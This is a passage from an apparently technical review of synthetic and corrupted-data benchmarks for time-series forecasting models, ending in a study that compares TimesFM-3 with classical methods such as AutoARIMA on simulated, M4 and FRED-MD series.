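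The first wave slowly changes in height and level. The second speeds up and slows down, and the third combines two waves that do so independently.

The fitted signals keep only some features of the recordings. Their frequencies run from 0.85 to 1.10 cycles per second in the first family and from 0.68 to 1.41 in the other two, which correspond to plausible heart rates of 51 to 66 and 41 to 85 beats a minute. But their smooth waves lack the sharp spike that each heartbeat makes in an electrocardiogram. Haque and colleagues also filtered the pulse recordings to a band of frequencies before the fit, which normally removes slow drift, so the fitted drift terms probably understate the real drift. The testers chose the noise levels themselves, and the signals contain no outliers or breaks.

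Each signal has 3,000 values, ten per second. The models train on 70 signals, use 10 for validation and forecast 20 others with different parameters. They read 50 values and forecast the next 100. Besides the mean absolute error, Haque and colleagues measure the error in the forecast's main frequency and the phase error, which is how far the forecast and true waves are out of step. The table gives averages over the three families for six of the twelve models. MICN-Mean is a convolutional network.

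| Model | Mean absolute error | Frequency error | Phase error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICN-Mean | 0.011 | 0.001 | 6.6 |
| PatchTST | 0.027 | 0.001 | 6.8 |
| N-BEATS | 0.028 | 0.014 | 22.0 |
| DLinear | 0.079 | 0.032 | 54.4 |
| Linear | 0.081 | 0.036 | 55.0 |
| Autoformer | 0.089 | 0.106 | 73.3 |

Haque and colleagues conclude that linear models are systematically biased and that their forecasts collapse to a simple oscillation or the overall average. The paper's statistical comparison is more mixed. Six of the nine nonlinear models have significantly lower absolute error than Linear, but Autoformer, ModernTCN and a two-layer network do not.

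For the noise tests, the models train on clean signals, and noise is added only to the test signals, at 40, 30 and 20 decibels. Noise disturbed the phase of the drift-harmonic forecasts most and hardly affected the phase-modulated ones. Training on clean data doesn't favor rules that resist noise. A linear rule that uses only the last two values and one that averages over all 50 both forecast a clean sine wave perfectly. But at a frequency of 1, the two-value rule passes about three times the noise variance on to the forecast, and the averaging rule only about 4% of it. In SynTSBench the training data also contain noise, so those models can learn to average.

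Another test uses frequencies outside the models' training range, such as drift-harmonic signals with frequencies as low as 0.35 and as high as 1.60. All the models lose accuracy as the frequency moves further from that range. The linear models' frequency and phase errors change least, but only because they were already large, as with SegRNN in SynTSBench.

### Why linear models win in one benchmark and lose in the other

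Tan and colleagues found the opposite in SynTSBench, where DLinear was the best of fifteen models on seven of ten periodic signals.

| | SynTSBench, periodic signals | TimeSynth |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Earlier and later parts of one series | Different signals with different frequencies |
| Input and horizon | 96 values; 24 to 192 steps | 50 values; 100 steps |
| DLinear | First on 7 of 10 signals | Ninth of 12 models |
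| Autoformer | Last on 7 of 10 signals | Level with FITS, the worst linear model |

The shape of the signals is unlikely to be the reason. DLinear lost on a triangle wave, a square wave and an exponentially modulated sine wave, but its mean squared error was below 0.0001 on the triangle and modulated waves. No model did well on the square wave, where errors ranged from 0.085 to 0.292.

Haque and colleagues attribute the linear models' poor results on drift harmonics to drift that these models cannot represent. However, a drifting wave of this kind follows an exact linear rule with six past values, four for a wave whose height changes steadily and two for the trend. A phase-modulated wave also nearly follows a linear rule if the modulation is shallow, because it is a sum of sine waves and only a few of them matter.

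The rule depends on the frequency, though, which makes the most important difference. In the two-value rule for a plain sine wave, with ten values per second, the weight on the last value is 1.72 at a frequency of 0.85 and 1.54 at 1.10. DLinear needs only one rule in SynTSBench because it trains and tests on the same wave. In TimeSynth, it must use one set of weights for 70 training waves and 20 new ones. A forecast whose frequency is off by 0.05 is half a cycle out of step at the end of the ten-second horizon. A nonlinear network can estimate the frequency from the input and adjust its rule to match.

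A single linear rule can also forecast the whole band approximately. Tuned to the middle of the band, the two-value rule misses the next value by up to 9% of the wave's height. A well-chosen rule with four values misses by at most 0.4%, but its weights are about 3.3, −4.7, 3.3 and −1. Forecasting 100 steps ahead takes many more values and larger weights that nearly cancel. TimeSynth trained its linear models with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.01, which is 10 to 100 times the setting for the other models. This penalty may have kept them from a much better solution. In the benchmark by Janßen and colleagues, R-Linear was likewise far less accurate than its weights could have made it.

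Two short experiments would separate these causes. One would train DLinear on a single TimeSynth signal and have it continue that signal, and the other would train it on 70 signals again with a weaker penalty. Until someone runs them, the results are compatible, since linear models do very well on a clean, regular series when retrained for each one, but poorly when one model has to handle many series with different cycles.

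Autoformer's result needs separate caution because the printed settings list only 2 training epochs for it and PatchTST, but an early-stopping patience of 80 epochs. These settings probably contain a misprint.

### Steering a simulator through a map of features

In *GRATIS*, Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019) describe series by their features and simulate new series to match those features, rather than fitting a formula to each recording. They generate the series with a mixture autoregressive model, which produces each value from one of several autoregressive equations, chosen at random with fixed probabilities.

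For example, suppose the generator tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between coefficients of 1.1 and 0.5, with innovations of variance 1. The coefficient of 1.1 alone would make the series explode, but the mixture is stable because the average of the squared coefficients, 0.73, is below 1. The best forecast is 0.8 times the last value $x$, the average of the two equations' forecasts. Its expected squared error is $1 + 0.09x^2$, which is 1 when $x = 0$ and 3.25 when $x = 5$. A single autoregressive process with constant variance cannot reproduce this changing uncertainty, yet the tester still knows the best forecast.

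The same model can produce occasional extreme values if one of its equations has a very different mean and is used with a probability of only 1%. These extreme values are innovational outliers because later values depend on them. Additive outliers have to be inserted in a separate step.

Kang and colleagues generate varied data by drawing the number of equations (one to five) and all the coefficients at random for each series. The default periods suit yearly, quarterly, monthly and weekly data. For hourly data, the user can add together series with daily and weekly periods in random proportions, which would supply the cycle that SynForecast's training data lacked. Sprangers and colleagues' library includes a generator inspired by GRATIS, but it targets only four features.

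The map of features comes from a 2017 paper by Kang and co-authors. Each series becomes a list of numbers, such as the strength of its trend, the strength of its seasonality and the size of its largest level shift. A statistical method then reduces the list to two coordinates, so that every series is a point on a map and similar series lie close together. If real series occupy a region that contains no simulated ones, the simulator is missing something. GRATIS uses 26 features and turns the comparison into a number. It divides the map into 30 × 30 cells and calculates

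$$\text{miscoverage} = \frac{\text{cells with real series but no simulated ones}}{900}$$

By this measure, GRATIS leaves out very little of the M4 competition data. However, the measure divides by all the cells in the map, including those with no real series. If real series occupy 400 of 900 cells and the simulated set misses 18 of those 400, the miscoverage is 2%, although the simulator has missed 4.5% of the occupied cells. Larger sets also cover more. The 617 monthly series of the M1 competition have a miscoverage of 13% against the 1,428 of M3, while M3 has a miscoverage of 2% against M1. One series is enough to fill a cell, so a simulated set can cover the whole map and still place most of its series where real ones are rare. A model's average error over that set would then give too much weight to rare kinds of series. The features also describe one series at a time, so the map cannot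 be used to check whether simulated variables depend on each other as real ones do.

A tester can also choose a point on the map and generate series near it. The 2017 method changed the values of the series directly with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best. It took about 22,000 seconds to produce 100 series of 100 values with six target features. GRATIS applies the same kind of algorithm to the coefficients of the mixture model and is about 40 times faster with twice as many features.

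Altering the coefficients also gives the tester a known process, which the 2017 method does not. That process only approximately describes the chosen series, because the algorithm keeps the draw whose features best match the target. If the target is a strong trend, for instance, that draw probably contains more shocks in one direction than chance would produce, including in the window the models must forecast.

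### Outliers planted in power and traffic records

In *RobustTSF*, Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024) took recorded electricity use and road traffic, scaled each data set to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then corrupted 10% or 30% of the training values. A "constant" anomaly adds the same number to each affected value, a "Gaussian" anomaly adds a large random number, and a "missing" anomaly replaces the value with a constant. They added no anomalies to the test data. In the main experiments, an LSTM forecasts each value from the previous 16.

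Cheng and colleagues argue that training on absolute errors protects a model against constant and missing anomalies in the target as long as they affect less than half of the values, while training on squared errors does not. They assume that the input fully determines the correct target. If the process has random innovations, the protection is only partial. With innovations of standard deviation 1 and outliers of +10 in 30% of the targets, the mean of the target rises by 3 and the median by 0.57. A model trained on absolute errors learns to forecast the median, so its forecasts are still too high, but by much less than those of a model trained on squared errors.

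Outliers in the input window increase forecast error mainly when they fall near its end, as in the AR(1) example. On the electricity data, the mean absolute error was 0.182 with no anomalies. With constant anomalies at a rate of 20%, it was still 0.182 when they fell in the front part of the window, but rose to 0.219 when they fell at the back.

RobustTSF combines these two findings. It estimates a smooth trend, discards training windows whose last part is too far from that trend, and trains on the rest using absolute error as the loss. The table gives the mean absolute error on the traffic data with 30% anomalies.

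| Training method | No planted anomalies | Constant | Missing | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.196 | 0.233 | 0.446 | 0.292 |
| Absolute error | 0.194 | 0.231 | 0.295 | 0.233 |
| Detect, replace and retrain | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.280 | 0.218 |
| RobustTSF | 0.185 | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.202 |

Changing the loss alone provides about three quarters of RobustTSF's gain with missing anomalies, but almost none of it with constant ones, where the theory predicts a clear benefit. On the electricity data, the new loss helped with constant anomalies (0.239 against 0.206), so the theory may leave out something specific to the traffic series or to outliers in the inputs. The figures make every method look somewhat better than it is, because each comes from the epoch, out of 30, that scored best on the test set. RobustTSF still leads in the last-epoch results that Cheng and colleagues report.

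RobustTSF also beats ordinary training on data without added outliers. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the anomalies that sensor records inevitably contain. That may be right, but discarding unusual windows could also help for other reasons, such as removing rare events that the network might otherwise memorise. A tester could check by running the method on a simulated series known to contain no outliers.

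### Faults in the input and a clean target

More recent studies corrupt the input at test time, which puts outliers near the forecast origin. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models this way, including the time-series foundation models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, on six public data sets. Each model forecasts 96 steps from 336 values, once with the recorded input and once with a faulty copy, and the target is the recorded future in both cases. The benchmark has five levels of difficulty and places each fault where it should matter most, for example near a turning point or in a stretch that strongly affects a reference model's forecast.

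| Fault | Change to the input | Median rise in error, least to most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A spike, burst or brief shift, moved or stretched in time | −1% to 18% |
| Dependency fracture | Related variables respond to one event with the wrong delay, size or sign | 0% to 3% |
| Regime transition | Trend, level, cycle and noise change, and blocks of values go missing | 9% to 87,000% |
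| Cascading failure | One sensor's error spreads to other variables, which then lose values | 8% to 10,000% |

TimesFM has the largest figures for the last two faults, and the LSTM has the smallest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves accuracy but not robustness, and that models that are more accurate on clean data tend to be more fragile (a rank correlation of −0.54).

The faults are so large that these results support only limited conclusions. The mean squared error of the naive forecast rises from 1.2 to an average of about 260 under the last two faults. If the data have a standard deviation of about 1, as the errors on clean data suggest, those faults typically move the last value by about 16 standard deviations. A simple range check would catch most such readings before they reached a forecasting model.

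The fixed target matters even more, because in the regime transition the input changes to a new trend and level while the target continues the old pattern. A model that follows the new level therefore gets a very poor score, although following it would be right if the regime had really changed. A model that always forecast the training mean would have a perfect robustness ratio of 1. The LSTM and a similar recurrent network, the GRU, come close, at 1.07 and 1.14. Their internal values are bounded, so even an enormous input can move the forecast only by a limited amount. The same bounds would probably make them slow to follow a real shift of that size.

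The main correlation depends on how the models are ranked. Zhao and colleagues rank robustness by the median rise in error over all configurations. Half of the configurations contain mild faults and half contain severe ones, so the median falls between the two groups and represents neither well. The naive forecast ranks as the fourth most robust of the 21 models by this measure, but fourth from last by average error on faulty inputs. The foundation models do worst on average error, which supports the claim that they are fragile to extreme inputs. The claim that they lead on clean data fits only TimesFM, which came second, while Chronos and Moirai came eleventh and thirteenth.

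A tester can avoid the fixed-target problem by including both anomalies that affect only the input and anomalies that continue into the forecast period, which the forecast should follow. *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) tests both kinds, and also corrupts the training data, either at single points or over whole segments. Its method, Co-TSFA, consistently beat RobustTSF when the test data contained anomalous segments. RobustTSF selects training windows by their last few values, so it cannot learn which disturbances will last.

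Milder corruption has smaller effects. *EIDOS* (2026) introduces a foundation model and adds Gaussian noise to the inputs of GIFT-Eval, a public collection of forecasting tasks. With noise of 0.8 standard deviations, or a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 decibels, EIDOS's continuous ranked probability score, which measures error across the whole predicted distribution, rises by 32%. Chronos-2 is more accurate on clean inputs but loses accuracy faster as noise increases, and EIDOS is more accurate at the highest noise level. The result is plausible, though it comes from EIDOS's own developers.

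Testers still need a simple known signal to find out why a model reacts badly to outliers. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) adds outliers to a sine wave and compares two related models. Chronos-Bolt takes in continuous values, so a very large outlier dominates its internal representation, and the forecast worsens as the outlier grows. The original Chronos does well on average but sometimes puts an outlier in its forecast. In these tests, reading the input in blocks of 16 values helps when there are many outliers, because the blocks smooth them, but reading single values works better on the clean wave.

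### No clean reference, no optimum

The methods differ in what the tester knows and in how much real structure the data keep.

| Test bed | Best forecast | Clean series | Real structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted waves (TimeSynth) | Known | Known | Frequency and a few other parameters |
| Feature matching (GRATIS) | Known, approximately if selected by features | Known | Chosen features of single series |
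| Recorded series with planted outliers | Unknown | Unknown | All of it, apart from the planted changes |
| Recorded series with natural spikes | Unknown | Unknown | All of it |

Testing on natural spikes avoids the question of whether added outliers are realistic. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasts separately on price spikes, defined as test prices below the 5th or above the 95th percentile. By this definition, a tenth of the prices are spikes even in a calm year. The two best individual methods, one of them a version of Chronos-2, performed well on the spikes, and their combination performed best on both spikes and other prices. Researchers cannot rerun the same week without a natural spike, so the study compares different periods, which may also differ in other ways.

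Planting outliers restores the paired comparison, since the tester has the series with and without them. But the recorded series has outliers of its own, and a tester who assumes it is clean can underestimate the harm done by the planted ones. In the AR(1) example, planting ten outliers in a clean series raised the one-step error by 40%. If the series already has ten such outliers, planting ten more lowers the fitted coefficient from 0.42 to 0.29 and raises the error from 1.40 to 1.73, an increase of only 24%. The existing outliers also distort detection scores. If 2% of the recorded values are outliers and the tester plants another 1%, a detector that finds all of them will have two-thirds of its detections counted as false alarms.

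*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) raises the more basic objection that corrupting observed values does not change the process behind them. Such tests measure how much a model suffers from bad inputs, but not how it would respond if, say, the process's trend or seasonality changed. TS-Fault's regime transition, for example, writes a new regime into the input but leaves the future in the old one. Testing a real change of regime requires a future that follows from the change, and a recorded series has only the future that actually happened.

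## TimesFM-3 against classical methods: do simulated results carry over to real series?

Simulated series can supply the future values that a recorded series lacks. They are also useful for testing time-series foundation models, because a model can't have trained on a series that didn't exist before the test, whereas it may have trained on a public one. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a 2025 preprint that traced 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6% were absent from every model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could change a model's MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points.

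Ebrahim and colleagues, statisticians at Alexandria University, simulated 7,200 series and used them to compare Google's TimesFM-3 with classical forecasting methods. They then ran the same methods on real series, so their study also tests whether the simulated results carry over.

### Nine processes and a frozen protocol

TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, is a transformer with 330 million parameters. It reads a series in blocks of 32 values and returns nine quantiles for each future step, with the median as the point forecast. The classical methods include Seasonal Naive and AutoETS, which also appeared in the SynForecast experiment. AutoARIMA automatically chooses the orders of an ARIMA model and fits it. Theta is a simple method that won M3, the competition before M4. A combination method averages the forecasts of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA.

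| Process | Main settings | Classical model of the right form |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | Coefficient 0.7 | ARIMA |
| ARMA(1,1) | Coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 | ARIMA |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, drift 0.3 | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA, period 12 | 0.6 from month to month, 0.5 from year to year | ARIMA |
| Exponential smoothing | Trend and a 12-month season | ETS |
| Level with a break | One jump of ten noise standard deviations | None |
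| Logistic growth | Rises from 20 and flattens near 200 | None |
| Intermittent demand | Zero in 70% of periods | None |
| AR(1) with changing variance | Coefficient 0.6 | ARIMA, for the mean only |

Each process is tested with histories of 24, 48, 96 and 200 values, which makes 36 scenarios of 200 series each. The 12 values after each history are the test window. The classical methods receive the true seasonal period along with the history, while TimesFM-3 receives only the history.

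The break comes 70% of the way through the history, which leaves about 7 values at the new level in the shortest series and 60 in the longest. It tests whether a method forecasts from the new level or returns to the old one. No method could foresee a break after the forecast origin. The jump is ten standard deviations, which is too obvious to test whether a method can detect it.

Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, before making any forecast. The evidence for this timing is weaker than it could be, because the dates on their own files put the last edit 22 minutes before the first forecast, but the first public copy appeared a day later. None of the five hypotheses was fully confirmed, which is some reassurance that they weren't written to fit the results. For example, the team expected ARIMA and exponential smoothing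 to win by the widest margin with 24 values, on series from the processes those methods model, but TimesFM-3 did better at that length. They defined the worst-case comparison below after fixing the protocol, and they label it as a later addition.

### The worst scenario for each method

For each scenario, Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's average MASE by that of the best method, so the best method has a ratio of 1. For the two seasonal processes, MASE divides the forecast error by the seasonal naive forecast's error on the historical data.

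| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst occurred | Worst ratio without the two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values | 1.62 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values | 4.69 |
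| Seasonal Naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Logistic growth, 48 values | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 scenarios and AutoARIMA in 10. In paired tests, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9, so it was not clearly more accurate, but it had the advantage of never failing badly.

On the AR(1) process, neither method had much room to improve. Ebrahim and colleagues did not include the optimal forecast, but its MASE can be calculated from the settings and is about 1.23 for a coefficient of 0.7 and twelve steps. With 200 values, TimesFM-3 scored 1.25 and AutoARIMA 1.27.

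The break also led to only small differences in error between the methods. TimesFM-3's error was 5% above that of the best classical method with 24 values, 5% below it with 48, 4% below with 96 and 2% above with 200. The prediction intervals differed much more. The classical 80% intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of the outcomes, because the jump inflates the estimated innovation variance, as outliers did in the worked AR(1) example. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%.

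### Seasonal data, with and without enough cycles

The next table gives the MASE on the seasonal ARIMA process.

| Length of history | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.029 | 3.602 | 2.284 | 1.321 |
| 48 | 1.021 | 1.720 | 1.014 | 1.295 |
| 96 | 1.005 | 2.407 | 0.886 | 1.124 |
| 200 | 1.053 | 1.085 | 0.886 | 1.161 |

With four or more yearly cycles, AutoARIMA's error is 21% to 24% below TimesFM-3's. Even Seasonal Naive beats TimesFM-3 at every length. Up to twelve steps ahead, the errors of the optimal forecast have a standard deviation that averages 1.22 times that of the innovations. For the year-on-year changes in the MASE divisor, the ratio is 1.44, so the lowest possible MASE is about 0.84. With 200 values, AutoARIMA's MASE is about 5% above this minimum and TimesFM-3's is about 38% above it. Ebrahim and colleagues also gave TimesFM-3 the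 month of the year as an extra input, but this raised its error in seven of eight scenarios on the two seasonal processes.

With 24 values, the classical methods fail for a different reason. They have only two cycles to fit and rarely choose a seasonal model. AutoETS chose one for none of the 200 exponential smoothing series and 8.5% of the seasonal ARIMA series, and AutoARIMA never chose one for either process. AutoETS therefore does badly even on the exponential smoothing process, for which it has exactly the right model. Its MASE there is 3.03, compared with 1.14 for Seasonal Naive.

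The selection rule explains why. AutoETS chooses the model with the lowest corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises parameters:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of values. A monthly seasonal model without a trend has 15 parameters: two smoothing weights, a starting level, 11 free seasonal values and the error variance. A model with neither trend nor season has 3. With 24 values, the penalties are 90 and 7, so AutoETS chooses the seasonal model only if that model cuts the error variance by a factor of about 31. With 48 values, the penalties are 45 and 7, and a factor of 2.2 is enough. AutoETS chose a seasonal model at this length for 98% of the seasonal ARIMA series and for every series simulated from an ETS process.

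The rule is sensible, since 15 parameters estimated from 24 values would usually forecast badly. A model can have the correct form and still be impossible to estimate from the available data. Seasonal Naive avoids this problem because it copies last year's values and estimates nothing. Even when Ebrahim and colleagues gave the ARIMA software the true orders for the seasonal process, 156 of the 200 fits to 24 values failed to converge. For the three ARIMA processes without a season, a model with the true orders is easy to fit, and choosing the orders automatically from 24 values instead raised the error by 10% to 14%.

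They repeated the seasonal scenarios with the standard R implementations and found the same failures, with one exception. On seasonal ARIMA series with 96 values, the Python version of AutoETS had a MASE of 2.41 and the R version 1.04. The Python version's worst ratio outside the two-cycle scenarios, 2.72, is therefore due to a software fault.

### How far TimesFM-3's robustness goes

Two thirds of the gap between TimesFM-3's worst ratio of 1.31 and AutoARIMA's 2.22 comes from the scenarios with two cycles. A forecaster who used Seasonal Naive on monthly data with only two cycles and AutoARIMA everywhere else would have had a worst ratio of 1.62. That rule benefits from hindsight, but many forecasters would choose it anyway.

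The ratio also depends on the seasonal information available to the classical methods. In a later version of the experiment, they had to detect seasonality with a statistical test that needs at least three cycles. With 24 values, Seasonal Naive no longer had the seasonal period, and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. AutoARIMA's error in that scenario stayed the same, but its ratio to the best method fell sharply because the best method's error was higher. Overall, the worst ratios were 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for AutoARIMA.

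Four of TimesFM-3's 16 wins are on intermittent demand, and they deserve little weight. Its MASE was 22% to 27% below that of the best classical method in the main comparison, but forecasting zero at every step did even better. Forecasting the median minimizes expected MASE, and the median is zero when 70% of the values are zero. A shop that stocked according to such a forecast would keep running out. When Ebrahim and colleagues instead used the mean of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles, its squared-error score was about the same as that of forecasting the historical average.

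Four other pretrained models were less robust. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Results for one foundation model are therefore a poor predictor of results for another, even within the same family.

Longer horizons reduce TimesFM-3's advantage. Between 25 and 48 steps ahead, AutoARIMA's worst ratio was lower than TimesFM-3's (1.41 against 1.80), even with the logistic series excluded. The logistic series with 200 values had already levelled off near 200 before the forecast origin, but TimesFM-3 forecast a decline, on average to 128 by step 48. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast declines.

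### Random settings, heavy tails and outliers

The main experiment uses one set of parameters per process, so its results could depend on those parameters. In a second experiment, Ebrahim and colleagues drew new parameters for every series. For example, AR(1) coefficients ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, and breaks ranged from 3 to 15 standard deviations of the noise in either direction. They then repeated this experiment with disturbances. For heavy tails, they replaced the Gaussian innovations with draws from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. For outliers, they gave each value in the history, but not the scored values, a 3% chance of moving by four to six robust standard deviations, a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. On intermittent series, an outlier multiplied the demand by five.

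| Version | Worst ratio, TimesFM-3 | Smallest worst ratio of a classical method | Scenarios TimesFM-3 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 1.31 | 2.22 | 16 |
| Random settings | 1.56 | 2.12 | 14 |
| Random settings, heavy tails | 1.54 | 2.32 | 15 |
| Random settings, outliers | 1.49 | 2.09 | 16 |
| Random settings, both | 1.56 | 2.30 | 19 |
| Random settings, seasonality tested | 1.55 | 1.58 | 16 |

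Drawing random parameters raised TimesFM-3's worst ratio more than any disturbance did. When the seasonal period was known, the worst ratio always occurred on logistic growth with 96 values. The versions are paired, using the same parameters and almost all of the same random draws.

Outliers mattered most on seasonal data. They shifted the ratio of the two errors in TimesFM-3's favour by about 14% on the seasonal ARIMA process and 10% on the exponential smoothing process, but by less than 1% on the AR(1) process. Without outliers, AutoARIMA was more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal ARIMA data at all three lengths of 48 values or more. With outliers, it was more accurate at two of the three, by 15% and 5%.

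The seasonal process may explain this. With the fixed settings, the best forecast for next January is roughly 1.5 times last January's value minus half the value from the January before. An outlier of 10 last January therefore raises the forecast by about 15. At an outlier rate of 3%, about 31% of series have at least one outlier in their last twelve values, and AutoARIMA does not remove them. TimesFM-3 probably gives any single past value less weight.

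Two features of the design make the outliers look less harmful than they are. At a rate of 3%, 48% of the 24-value histories contain no outlier at all, while a 200-value history contains six on average. The published summaries are also ratios between methods, so they would not change if outliers doubled the error of every method. The study therefore gives evidence about which method outliers hurt more, but little about how much they hurt TimesFM-3.

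### The transfer test on M4

Ebrahim and colleagues checked how realistic the simulated series were by placing them on a map of features, as in GRATIS. The four features were irregularity, trend strength, seasonal strength and the correlation between successive changes. They counted a real series as covered if some simulated series was about as close to it as other real series usually are. The fixed settings covered 48.5% of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, and the random settings covered 75.8%.

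They then tested whether closeness on the map helps to choose a method. For each M4 series, they used the results on the ten nearest simulated series to predict the ratio of TimesFM-3's error to AutoARIMA's. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual ratios was 0.06 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.125). Predicting the same ratio for every series would have worked just as well.

This is a weak result for the simulation, but a single series is also a very noisy test. Even in the simulated data, where the process and its parameters are known, length, parameters and type of disturbance together explain only 0.5% of the variation in that ratio on the AR(1) process and 23% on the seasonal ARIMA process. Most of the variation comes from chance in the few values that follow. A useful control would predict the ratio for some simulated series from their simulated neighbours. If the predicted and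 actual ratios were also nearly uncorrelated there, the failure on M4 would be due to noise rather than a lack of realism.

Averages over many series are more informative, and some of the simulated findings did not hold in those averages. Each M4 series had up to three forecast origins, with a horizon of 18 months.

| Comparison (MASE) | Simulated seasonal ARIMA | M4 monthly series |
|---|---|---|
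| Long history: AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 | 0.886 and 1.161 | 0.923 and 0.914 |
| Last 24 values only: AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 | 2.284 and 1.321 | 1.175 and 1.046 |
| Last 24 values only: Seasonal Naive | 1.029, the best method | 1.306, the worst method |

With long histories, AutoARIMA's large lead over TimesFM-3 disappeared on M4, where the difference between the two was not statistically significant. With two yearly cycles, AutoARIMA again did worse than TimesFM-3, but by 12% instead of 73%, and Seasonal Naive went from first place to last. This is probably because M4 series have stronger trends than the simulated ones and milder seasonal patterns than the seasonal ARIMA process. A method that ignores the season therefore loses less accuracy, and one that only copies last year misses the trend.

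On the M4 competition's official test period alone, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries that ranked fifth to seventh in 2018, and the four best entries beat every foundation model. The M4 results can't show whether the foundation models had an unfair advantage from training on M4 data. The documented training data of TimesFM-3 exclude M4's monthly series, but Google has not documented the simulated part of the training data. According to Sprangers and colleagues, the original TimesFM's training data included M4.

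### Economic data from after the training period

To rule out memorised test values, Ebrahim and colleagues used FRED-MD, a database of monthly US economic indicators. They forecast 101 series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the preceding 240 months as input. The documented training data of TimesFM-3 end in November 2023, before the forecast period.

AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607. The medians were closer, at 0.411 and 0.426. No test found a significant difference between the two methods. Much of the gap in the averages comes from a few series on which TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement too far. For example, it forecast that short-term interest rates would keep falling after the 2024 cuts, to levels far below the actual rates.

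The 101 series all cover the same 18 months of one economy, so a single surprise in interest rates or prices affects many of them at once. There are therefore far fewer than 101 independent tests, and the tie is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than the number of series suggests. Still, the result agrees with M4. Neither a well-chosen ARIMA model nor TimesFM-3 is clearly better on real series with a long history.

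### Unseen series of a familiar kind

Even when a test series is new, a model's training data may contain thousands of series from the same kind of process. Google trained TimesFM-3 partly on simulated series. For the original TimesFM, according to Sprangers and colleagues, Google built about three million series from ARMA processes, seasonal patterns, trends and step functions, and gave them a weight of 20% in training. Apart from the outliers and noise, these components are close to those in the 2020 recipe.

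A network trained on simulated series forecasts the next values of each series, then adjusts its weights according to the values that followed. For many simulated processes, the exact distribution of those values is known. In *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, Biswas and El Karoui (2026) prove that training on one simulated future gives the same adjustment, on average, as training on the exact distribution, but with more random variation.

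Suppose the last value of an AR(1) series with mean zero and a coefficient of 0.7 is 2. The next value might be 3.1 or −0.2, but training on many such series moves a network's forecast towards the optimal one, 1.4. If the coefficient varies between training series, the network learns to infer it from the history and from the range of coefficients in training, whereas AutoARIMA has only the history. This may be why TimesFM-3 did slightly better than AutoARIMA on AR(1) series with 24 values (1.417 against 1.485), though an ARIMA model with the correct orders did better than both (1.351).

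Some foundation models have also been trained on simulated outliers and breaks. Biswas and El Karoui list the generators used to produce training data for several of these models, including step functions, spikes and a generator named "Anomaly". A tester who adds spikes to a simulated series may therefore be testing a model on the kind of data it was trained on.

Training on similar processes doesn't invalidate a simulated test, because the same training helps on real series that behave like those processes. But the test can overstate how well the model will do on real series that behave differently.

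Ebrahim and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing simulated series of equal length and irregularity. TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on breaks, logistic growth and intermittent demand than on the five processes that classical models fit. Familiarity could explain this, but AutoARIMA also has the wrong model for those three processes, which would widen the gap too. It is also unclear which group should be more familiar, since simulated training data contain both autoregressive series and level shifts. Ebrahim and colleagues draw no conclusion from the direction of the effect.

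A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, with and without one family of processes, and test both versions on that family. Sprangers and colleagues removed one family at a time from the training data of two small models, but tested them on the real series in M4. Removing the classical processes, such as seasonal ARIMA, raised the error by about 2%, and the other families mattered less. They also cite an experiment on a larger model, TempoPFN, in which leaving out one generator, based on stochastic differential equations, raised the error on GIFT-Eval by about 26%. Because both experiments tested on real series, they don't measure how much training on a family inflates a model's accuracy on simulated series from that family.

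### Training on simulated series and testing on real ones

Models trained only on simulated series test transfer in a different way, because no recorded series can have leaked into their training data. Oreshkin and colleagues trained several networks on about a billion series from their simulator, SarSim0. It generates stable seasonal ARIMA series, combines two of them to produce a double season, such as a daily and a weekly cycle, and adds heavy-tailed noise. In the table, the GIFT-Eval scores are relative to Seasonal Naive, and the M-Series scores are MASE averages over M4 and three other collections.

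| Model | GIFT-Eval | M-Series |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST trained on SarSim0 | 0.837 | 0.877 |
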